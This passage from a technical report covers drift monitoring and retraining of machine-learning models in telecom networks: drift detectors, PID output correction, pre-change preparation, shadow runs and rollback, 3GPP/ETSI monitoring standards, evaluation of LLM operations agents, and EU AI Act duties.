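In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) compared the Dutch bank ING's usual monthly retraining with retraining triggered by a drift detector. The models forecast processor and memory use on eight servers two weeks ahead, giving 16 series covering about nine months. The team trained each model on eight weeks of data and used two more for tuning. The detector, FEDD, compared eight statistical features of the latest two weeks, such as variance and autocorrelation, with those of an eight-week reference window. If it had raised an alarm by the end of a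 week, the team retrained that model on all available data.

The alarms led to 50% to 67% fewer retrainings. The forecasts were better for seven series, equal for one and worse for eight. Averaged over all 16, the error was about 0.8% higher, which seems a small loss of accuracy for halving the work.

Most of that loss came from a single server, Machine 3, where the error rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. Its load changed often and suddenly, but only briefly. After each alarm, FEDD pauses until it has a new reference window. For about six weeks it raised no alarm on the processor series, although the load had changed considerably. The first retraining also came too early, when the data contained little of the new pattern. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest retraining on a fixed schedule for series like this and in response to alarms for the rest.

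An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer advantage for scheduled retraining. It tested a neural network that detects anomalies, retraining it either on a schedule or when FEDD raised an alarm. On 67 series of internet traffic from Yahoo, the network's F1 was 0.37 without retraining, 0.41 with retraining on alarm and 0.46 with weekly retraining. On 17 series of server measurements, F1 was 0.31 without retraining, 0.36 with retraining on alarm and 0.37 with daily retraining. Each series covered only five days to two months, so the study can't show how the policies compare over a year.

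All these models trained on only the newest data. For the Yahoo series, keeping the old data reduced the F1 of weekly retraining to 0.42. But for another detector, which uses a mathematical transformation of the series, dropping the old data reduced the score from 0.25 to 0.19. An operator has to test both options for each type of model.

The type of alarm probably explains part of the disagreement. LEAF bases its alarms on the model's errors, while FEDD monitors only the data, so it can raise an alarm for a harmless change or miss a harmful one. A sensible compromise is to retrain when there is an alarm but also set a maximum model age, so that a model doesn't stay in service indefinitely if the detector never raises one.

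### Correcting the output

If a forecast is wrong by a steady amount, engineers can correct it without changing the model. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* borrows a method from industrial control, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It computes a correction u from the recent errors e:

u(t) = K_p × e(t) + K_i × ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + K_d × de/dt

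Here e is the measured value minus the corrected forecast. The first term responds to the latest error, the second to the sum of all past errors, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constant K in each term sets the strength of that response.

Suppose a model keeps forecasting 100 GB while the true traffic is 120 GB. With K_i = 0.5 and the other constants at zero, the successive errors are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 GB, and the corrected forecast soon approaches 120 GB. If traffic then drops back to 100 GB, the correction remains and makes the next forecast about 20 GB too high.

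The study applied this to two neural networks that forecast traffic in Milan ten minutes ahead, and tuned the constants for each cell in 200 trials. K_i is at most 0.0032 in the published examples. With K_i at 0.001, the integral term alone would take almost five days to remove half of a constant error, so it suits lasting changes better than surges.

The researchers added artificial drift to the data as extra traffic that grew slowly, appeared suddenly or moved around the city. They report the largest average "mitigation" in mean absolute error for a slowly growing local hotspot, at 30.18% for one network and 12.74% for the other. In the other four cases, it was 17% to 26% for the first network and 6% to 9% for the second.

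The paper gives no formula for mitigation, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. If drift raises an error from 10 to 15, a 30% cut in the whole error brings it to 10.5, but a 30% cut in the increase brings it only to 13.5. The study also never compares the correction with retraining, although the correction is meant to avoid retraining. Because all the artificial drift was extra traffic, it probably produced the steady errors that a PID controller handles best.

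The method needs true values soon after each prediction, so it is little help for forecasts 180 days ahead. It also can't repair a classifier that confuses two services, because adding or subtracting an amount can't correct a wrong label.

### Preparing before a planned change

Operators know the date of many changes in advance. Yu and colleagues use that time to prepare the models whose failure after a cell upgrade they had measured. Their system, RANPilot, has three stages:

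1. It builds a simplified software copy of the planned network. The copy reproduces how radio units share links, hand over users and follow control policies, without simulating every radio wave. Ten minutes of real measurements supply typical traffic and signal conditions, and the copy generates ten minutes of data for the new layout.
2. A neural network trained on such data extends them to an hour with more varied conditions, and the operator's models train on the result before the change.
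3. After the change, RANPilot selects the real measurements that differ most from normal traffic and trains the models on them first.

They measured the time from the change until a model reached 95% of the best performance it could achieve.

| Model and change | Retraining after the change | RANPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput predictor, new cell | 29 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Anomaly detector, two radio units sharing a link | 19.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
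| Anomaly detector, two separate cells | 23.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Resource controller, new cell | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |

Most of the delay in ordinary retraining came from waiting for data. Collecting enough data for the throughput predictor took 25 of the 29 minutes, but only 0.9 minutes with RANPilot. Immediately after the change, the prepared anomaly detectors had accuracies of 89.1% and 97.5%, while the unprepared ones had 30.3% and 50.1%. Adding random noise to old data instead of simulating the new layout helped the throughput predictor very little, because noise doesn't contain the new handovers.

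RANPilot works only for planned changes, and it assumes that users and surroundings stay much the same. Yu and colleagues designed it for a single base station with one to four cells, and their testbed had two radio units. When they moved the system to a site with no earlier measurements, the synthetic data resembled the real traffic much less. An operator without a simulator can instead use data from cells that have already had the same upgrade. A model shared by many cells can learn from that data before the next batch of upgrades.

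### Checks before a replacement goes live

A retrained model is a new model, and a lower error on last week's data is not enough reason to install it. At ING, a data scientist has to check each model before it goes into service, so the team retrains at the end of the week instead of when an alarm goes off, which might be at night.

Engineers first test the new version on old conditions. They keep a fixed collection of past periods, such as an ordinary week, a public holiday, a storm, a lockdown and some recorded faults, and never train on it. They run both the current and new versions on each period, because a model retrained during a lockdown might do well on last week's traffic and fail when commuters return. The operator can reject a new version if its error is, say, more than 10% higher than the current version's in any condition that could return. The collection should exclude conditions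 that can't return, such as the packet format before a permanent software update.

Next comes a shadow run, in which the new version receives live data but its output has no effect on the network. It reveals practical faults, such as a missing input or a wrong unit, and it allows a fair comparison because both versions forecast the same days. Suppose the daily error has a standard deviation of 0.03 for each version, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The standard deviation of the difference is then:

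0.03 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.0134

The operator needs (2.8 × 0.0134 / 0.01)² ≈ 14 days to have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level. If it compared the new version's errors with the old version's errors from a different period, the two sets of errors would no longer be correlated, and the test would need about 141 days for each version. Both figures assume that one day's errors don't depend on the previous day's.

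A shadow run can't score a 180-day forecast in time, but engineers can still list the stations where the two versions disagree most and ask planners which forecast is more plausible. A shadow run also can't fully test a radio controller, because nobody sees what effect its settings would have had.

A new controller therefore needs a limited release, running a few areas while similar areas keep the old version. Puffer's random assignment of sessions is a good model for this. Puffer also shows why a few days may be too short. Sessions using Memento's predictor stalled less over the whole trial, but on some days those using the old predictor stalled much less. A controller's trial should start in cells with spare capacity, where a mistake does little harm, and then include busy cells, because mistakes are harder to notice where there is spare capacity.

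Staff should write the rollback rule before the release, when nobody has a reason yet to defend the new version. The rule might require the operations team to restore the previous version within an hour if the error in the trial cells is 20% above that in the comparison cells on two days running. The team must store the previous version with its input processing and alarm thresholds, since a threshold set for one anomaly detector may be wrong for another. It should also rehearse the rollback, because the old version may no longer work on current data if someone has redefined a KPI since. In that case, the only quick alternative is to replace the model with a simple rule.

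### How automatic retraining absorbs bad data

A system that retrains automatically on every alarm is most likely to retrain when the data are broken, because broken feeds are a common cause of alarms. When the partial probe failure cut the recorded traffic on the Czech network to less than half, a model retrained on those weeks would have learnt the wrong traffic level. Its measured error would have fallen while the fault lasted, because it would have been scored against the same faulty records. After the repair, its forecasts would have been far too low.

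Missing data can have a similar effect. At ING, FEDD could not handle gaps, so the team joined the readings on either side. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues saw no false alarms from this, but warn that many gaps could distort a series enough to cause one. They recommend monitoring missing values alongside the detector. Faulty data can also distort an output correction. If a counter records zero for one day while the model forecasts 100 GB, a correction with K_i = 0.001 and ten-minute steps lowers the forecast by about 13 GB by the end of the day. Operators should freeze retraining and corrections when the feed fails its checks.

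Frequent retraining can also make a fault detector treat a fault as normal. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when a cell drops 20% more calls than it did during training, and a failing part increases the drops by 5% a week. If the operator retrains the detector every week on the latest data, the increase since the last training never reaches 20%, so there is no alarm. After a year the cell drops almost 13 times as many calls. Comparing each new version's baseline with a fixed reference period would reveal the increase within weeks.

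The model's own actions can mislead it too. Suppose half of all heavy-load hours would be congested, and engineers use the forecasts to prevent 90% of those cases. The records then show congestion in only 5% of heavy-load hours:

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − share prevented) = 50% × (1 − 0.9) = 5%

A model retrained on these records forecasts 5%, the engineers stop acting, and congestion returns. The next retrained model forecasts congestion again, so the forecasts can swing back and forth with no change in demand. A controller that switches off quiet frequency bands can instead keep them off indefinitely, because the retrained model learns to expect no traffic on them.

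Operators have to record every action and include it in the training data, so that the model can distinguish a quiet cell from one that engineers relieved. They also need some cases in which nobody acted, such as the control cells used to measure precision. If a randomly chosen tenth of the flagged cells are controls, engineers can leave the other flagged cells out of the training data and count each control ten times. The retrained model then learns how often congestion occurs when nobody intervenes.

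## Who has to monitor: standards, suppliers and law

An operator can log, score and roll back a model only if it has access to the model. Many models run inside a supplier's equipment or software, and the operator sees only what the supplier's interfaces expose. Telecom standards describe what those interfaces should offer. From 2 December 2027, EU law will also require monitoring for a small group of models.

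One 3GPP group writes the standards for base stations and the radio interface, and another writes the protocols for phones and the core network, according to *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025). The groups don't all use the same AI terms. A 3GPP draft, *TR 22.850* (2025), compares their terms, including those for evaluating and monitoring performance. If a supplier claims to support "3GPP model monitoring", the operator has to ask which standard the supplier means.

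### What management software has to offer

TS 28.105 is the general standard for managing models. Its European edition, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), states that a running model may get worse as the state of the network changes. In the standard, a producer is software that offers a management service, and a consumer is whoever uses that service. Typically, the producer is a supplier's product and the consumer is the operator or one of its systems.

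In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A supplier can therefore comply without offering everything in this table:

| What the consumer can do | Wording |
|---|---|
| Obtain a model's outputs, its measured performance and the actions that followed | shall |
| Set a policy for when the producer may load a new model | shall |
| Receive the history of a model's outputs | should |
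| Request an updated model and learn how the update went | should |
| Switch the AI function on or off | should |
| Identify models that may be making KPIs worse | should |

These clauses require the software to offer a function but don't require the operator to use it. The producer can evaluate a model periodically, at an interval the operator can configure. The standard suggests basing the interval on how fast the network changes but gives no figure.

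Retraining works in a similar way. Each model's record can link to a threshold monitor, a list of measurements and limits that the producer uses to determine when the model needs retraining. The consumer can ask for one, but the link is optional, and the operator and supplier have to choose the measurements and limits themselves.

The supplier keeps a lot of discretion over retraining. When an operator requests it, the producer decides when to start and may use all, some or none of the training data the operator offers. Some producers only run models and cannot retrain them. They may respond to a request by downloading new software or a file of parameters, and the operator doesn't necessarily learn which. It can receive a notice that the update succeeded, or that time ran out before the model met the requirements. The same software may both train and test a model, so an operator should score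 every update on its own data.

According to ETSI, if a model in live use harms the network, the operator can switch the AI function off and run the network without it, or reinstall an earlier model that worked better. The operator again decides how bad the model has to be before taking either step.

### From a wrong prediction to a retrained model

The core network has a more detailed procedure. 3GPP's *TS 23.288* (2024) covers the network data analytics function (NWDAF), which supplies statistics and predictions to other parts of the network, and has a clause of its own on accuracy monitoring. The NWDAF has an analytics part, which runs models, and a training part, which produces them. 3GPP's *Model Evaluation Metrics Enhancement* (2025), a draft amendment that reprints much of the clause, makes it possible to follow a prediction through the system:

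1. Another network function subscribes to a prediction and asks for its accuracy. It can set a threshold, a reporting interval and a minimum number of predictions to count.
2. The analytics part sends the prediction, with a confidence and a validity period.
3. When the predicted time arrives, the analytics part collects the true values and computes the share of predictions that were correct.
4. If that share is below the threshold, it can report the accuracy to the subscriber, send an updated prediction, or tell the subscriber to stop using the predictions for a while.
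5. The training part receives the accuracy figures, or compares predictions with true values itself.
6. The training part selects another model or retrains the existing one, and notifies the model's users that it has degraded.

The analytics part usually measures accuracy, the subscriber receives the notices, and the training part decides whether to retrain the model. All three are software, so an operator's staff may not see the notices unless someone also sends them to the operations centre.

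The procedure leaves the meaning of "correct" to whoever implements it. This is a serious gap for forecasts of a quantity, which are almost never exactly right. Suppose five load forecasts are off by 4%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 30%. Their accuracy is 40% if the supplier counts errors up to 10% as correct, but 80% if it counts errors up to 20%. This measure also doesn't reflect how large the other errors are. If the worst error grows from 30% to 90%, accuracy under the 20% limit stays at 80%, although the mean error rises from 14.4% to 26.4%.

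The draft amendment tries to fix this for Release 20 by adding a loss value, computed from the differences between predicted and actual values. Eight companies proposed it, including one operator, China Telecom. They warn that without the change, the output quality of most analytics "can not be assessed properly". The subscriber would choose the type of loss, and the engineers who write the protocols would define the detailed list of types. If a model has several outputs, the loss would be a plain or weighted average over them, which can hide one bad output just as a network-wide average can hide a bad cell.

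Subscribers should use the option to set a minimum number of predictions. If a model is 95% accurate and the threshold is 90%, there is a 7.5% chance that accuracy measured over 20 predictions falls below the threshold even though nothing is wrong. With 200 predictions, the chance is about 0.1%.

The true values used to score a forecast come from the same network functions that supply its inputs, so a faulty counter can distort both the forecast and its score. The same can happen after automatic retraining. Only an independent measurement would reveal the distortion.

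Subscribers can also report that they acted on a prediction, when they acted, and whether the action will affect the true value. Engineers can then exclude those predictions from the score. If the subscriber acts on every prediction, none remain to be scored, and the operator needs a control group, as it does for congestion warnings.

Accuracy checking is optional in the NWDAF. When a subscription moves to an NWDAF that can't check accuracy, the accuracy reports end and the subscriber receives a notice. Operators should treat that notice as an alarm, because the predictions can continue without the reports. By default, the NWDAF also sends predictions that fall below the accuracy level the subscriber requested, along with their confidence, but subscribers can choose to receive only those that meet it.

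### Models on the radio link and in O-RAN

True values are harder to get for models that manage the radio link itself. A base station can aim its signal in many directions, called beams. Measuring them all takes time, so a phone might measure 8 beams and a model might use the results to predict which of 32 is best. Checking a prediction requires the phone to measure all 32, so checking every prediction would remove the model's benefit. Checking one in every 50 would raise the average number of beams measured per prediction from 8 to 8.48, or by 6%.

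The model may run in the phone, where the operator has no access to it. 3GPP's Release 18 study of AI on the radio interface, TR 38.843, considered several ways to monitor such models. The phone can send measurements from which the network computes the model's accuracy, or it can compute the accuracy itself and either let the network decide what to do or make that decision too. If the phone does both, the operator depends on the phone's manufacturer to notice drift. For models that locate phones, the study considered checking the estimates against reference devices at known positions.

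In O-RAN, the AI workflow includes feedback from where a model runs to where engineers manage and train models. Subudhi and colleagues put drift handling in the non-real-time RIC, whose tasks take longer than a second. The near-real-time RIC acts within 10 milliseconds to a second. If conditions change suddenly and drift takes five minutes to detect, a program that chooses a setting every 100 milliseconds makes 3,000 choices in that time, so the near-real-time RIC needs its own rule for returning to a standard setting.

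Subudhi and colleagues took the 25% error limit for retraining from earlier research and describe it as the boundary of the service agreement. An operator would have to work out its own limit from its service agreements, allowing for each cell's spare capacity.

Both 3GPP and O-RAN separate analytics from control. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* says one advantage is that several control loops can reuse the same forecast. But if the forecast drifts, it can cause errors in every loop that uses it. In O-RAN, the forecast, the control program and the base station may also come from three different companies, so the operator has to decide which company investigates when service gets worse.

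### Models that others supply

A supplier that monitors its own model has more expertise than most operators and can compare many networks, but it can miss a loss of accuracy that affects only one customer. Suppose a new version lowers the forecast error from 0.10 to 0.09 for nine operators and raises it to 0.15 for the tenth. The average error falls to 0.096, so the supplier sees an improvement. The tenth operator will find out only by measuring the new version's error on its own network.

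An optional feature of TS 23.288 allows the training part to describe the data behind a model, including the range, mean, standard deviation and distribution of each input, the sources, and when the data were collected. The operator can use this description as a reference window without seeing the training data. Suppose the description gives a mean of 400 active users per cell, a standard deviation of 100 and a maximum of 900. If the operator's cells now average 520 users, the mean has moved by 1.2 standard deviations. If some cells reach 1,100 users, the model is extrapolating there. Like any test of inputs alone, this comparison can't detect a change in P(y | x).

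TS 28.105 also makes the version number a mandatory part of a model's record and allows the producer to notify the consumer when it changes. An operator can mark the dates of these changes on its error charts and check for a jump at each one. This works only if the supplier issues a new number every time it retrains the model, so the operator should require this in the contract.

The contract should also settle what the standards leave open:

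- how the supplier defines a correct prediction, and which error measure it reports
- how much notice the operator gets before an update, and whether it can postpone one
- how long the previous version stays available
- who pays for true values that don't arrive on their own
- what error entitles the operator to switch the model off

If the supplier retrained the model because the network changed, an operator that uses its right to postpone the update keeps running a model that has drifted. Briefly running the new version in shadow mode beside the old one is usually better than refusing updates for months.

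In vertical federated learning, several organisations train a model together without exchanging their data, and each holds different information about the same users. TS 23.288 notes that the consumer can't fetch a model trained this way. The consumer therefore has no model file to inspect and has to rely on its own scores and on the accuracy reports of whoever leads the training.

### Language models in the operations centre

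An operations agent is a program in which a language model reads alarms, trouble tickets and network records, then suggests a cause or carries out a repair. The model often runs on its provider's computers. If the provider replaces it with a new version, the agent's behavior may change overnight even though no file in the operator's own systems has changed. The new version may do better on the provider's tests but read the operator's alarm codes less accurately.

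The agent can also make mistakes when the language model has not changed. Suppose engineers moved a cell's traffic from router A to router B last month, but the inventory still lists router A. When the cell loses its connection, the agent reasons correctly from the inventory and recommends restarting the wrong router. Retraining or replacing the model would not help, because the error is in the records.

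If unrecorded changes make 2% of inventory entries wrong each month and nobody corrects them, about 11% are wrong after six months. An answer that depends on five entries then has a 45% chance of using at least one wrong entry, if the errors are independent.

Operators can monitor the model by testing it on a fixed set of solved incidents. For each incident, staff save the alarms, tickets and records as they stood when it began, along with the confirmed cause and the acceptable repairs. The agent works through the set without access to the live network, and staff compare its answers with the saved causes and repairs. They repeat the test whenever the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools or the record format changes. A weekly run is also sensible, since a provider might change a model without changing its name.

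The saved records must end at the start of the incident. Tickets often contain the engineer's closing note, and an agent that can read it will appear to have solved the incident itself. Training a forecast on outcomes that were not yet known at the time of the forecast is the same mistake. The set should also include false alarms that need no action, or an agent that always recommends a repair will score too well.

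Suppose the set has 200 incidents. The old version found the cause in 164 and the new one finds it in 156, a fall from 82% to 78%. To judge this fall, the operator needs the result for each incident and not just the totals. Let b be the number of incidents that only the old version solved and c the number that only the new version solved. If the two versions are equally good, the probability of at least b losses among the b + c changed results is:

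p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

With 14 losses and 6 gains, p is 5.8%, so the fall could well be chance. With 8 losses and no gains, the net fall is the same, but p is about 0.4%. In either case, staff should read the incidents that the new version lost. If one of its answers would have shut down a healthy site, that alone may be a reason to reject the version.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so before any update the operator should run the old version on the test set several times to learn how much its results vary. If ten of 200 results differ between two runs of the same version, ten differences after an update are very little evidence that the new version behaves differently.

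A fixed set of incidents doesn't test how the model handles new kinds of fault, and part of it becomes irrelevant as the operator retires equipment. Staff can add recent incidents each quarter but should report the score on the original ones separately, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in the model. If the provider trains on customers' data, a later version may have been trained on the incidents in the regular set, so staff should also keep some in reserve.

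This test uses saved records, so it can't detect errors in the current ones. To find those, the operator needs to check a random sample of inventory entries against the equipment itself. If the agent still solves the saved incidents but its live suggestions get worse, the likely cause is the current records or the tools that read them.

The studies with operator involvement, such as those by Malacarne and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, don't provide operators' own figures from 2025 and 2026, which would show how often these failures happen. Neither study followed a language-model agent through a provider's update. The trade press offers suppliers' announcements. Blackman (2026), in *Blue Planet intros AI agents to fight OSS drift*, covers a new configuration platform with agents for operations support systems (OSS), the software operators use to run their networks. A product launch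 suggests that suppliers expect demand, but it doesn't measure how well such agents perform over time.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of "critical digital infrastructure" as high-risk. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, defines that infrastructure by reference to a list in an earlier directive on critical entities. The list covers telecom and internet operators, since it includes public communications networks, internet exchange points, data centres and cloud services.

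Most of their models are probably outside the category, because few are safety components. The recital describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

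| Model | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity forecast or video-quality estimate | Not high-risk | It protects neither people nor equipment directly |
| Malicious-traffic detector | Not high-risk if used only for cybersecurity | The recital excludes it |
| Fire alarm control in a data centre | High-risk | The recital gives this as an example |
| Controller that switches off quiet cells | Unclear | Its purpose is to save energy, but a failure could block emergency calls |

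The last case is unclear because the definition in Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, is wider than the recital and also covers a component whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Under that wording, a controller that could cut off emergency calls might qualify even though protection is not its purpose. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, so an operator with such a model should get legal advice. The operator should also use the consolidated text, because the amending law of 2026 changed more than the dates.

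If a system is high-risk, the duties depend on the operator's role. Under Article 26, a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system on that basis
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
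- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights

The duty on input data relates most closely to data drift. If a network changes so much that its data no longer suits the model's purpose, the operator may be in breach even if it has not yet measured any loss of accuracy.

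Article 72 applies to the provider, which develops the AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must set up a documented monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, and use it to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. Deployers may supply some of the data.

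Neither article sets an error limit or a checking interval. The instructions for use partly fill this gap, because they have to state the system's accuracy, any maintenance it needs and how often. An operator should therefore read them before buying a high-risk system. If they give an accuracy figure but no way to measure it on a live network, the operator will struggle to show that it is monitoring the system properly.

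An operator that builds its own high-risk model and puts it into service is both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties. An operator that retrains a supplier's model also becomes a provider if the retraining is a substantial modification, which broadly means a change that the original provider's assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Routine retraining within a plan the provider has already assessed should not count, but fine-tuning on the operator's own initiative is more likely to.

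These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. As of October 2026, neither Article 26 nor Article 72 binds an operator of a high-risk network model. The Act won't require accuracy monitoring for models outside the high-risk category even after the duties start. Contracts may still require it indirectly, because a customer whose service agreement guarantees a certain throughput can claim for a shortfall whether a drifted model or a broken cable caused it.

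### Official guidance

The US guidance is advice. An operator can ignore it without breaking a law, unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

The NSA, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and their partners published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It names drift as one of three main risks to the data behind AI, along with a compromised data supply chain and maliciously altered data. This gives security teams a reason to care about drift. The document advises organisations to monitor a system's inputs and outputs and to retrain the system on new data when those inputs or outputs change, but this advice needs an exception for changes caused by broken data feeds.

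In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies followed with *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology controls physical equipment, such as pumps, switches and cooling plant. The guidance lists model drift among the risks, calls for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and encourages owners to demand transparency from suppliers about the AI in their products. It applies directly to a model that controls the power or cooling of an exchange. It applies less directly to a traffic forecast, but its advice to keep a fail-safe is just as useful for a radio controller.

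NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 is voluntary too. It recommends monitoring how an AI system behaves in production and regularly monitoring pre-trained models from third parties. It also warns that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than other software because of drift. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, does not give operators an accuracy limit to adopt.

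An operator can make this advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts. A clause that only asks a supplier to "follow NIST guidance on monitoring" would be hard to enforce, because the guidance contains no figures. A better clause specifies the measure, the limit and the deadline. For example, the supplier might have to report the NRMSE for each region every week, and investigate within two working days if it exceeds 0.12 in any region for two weeks running.
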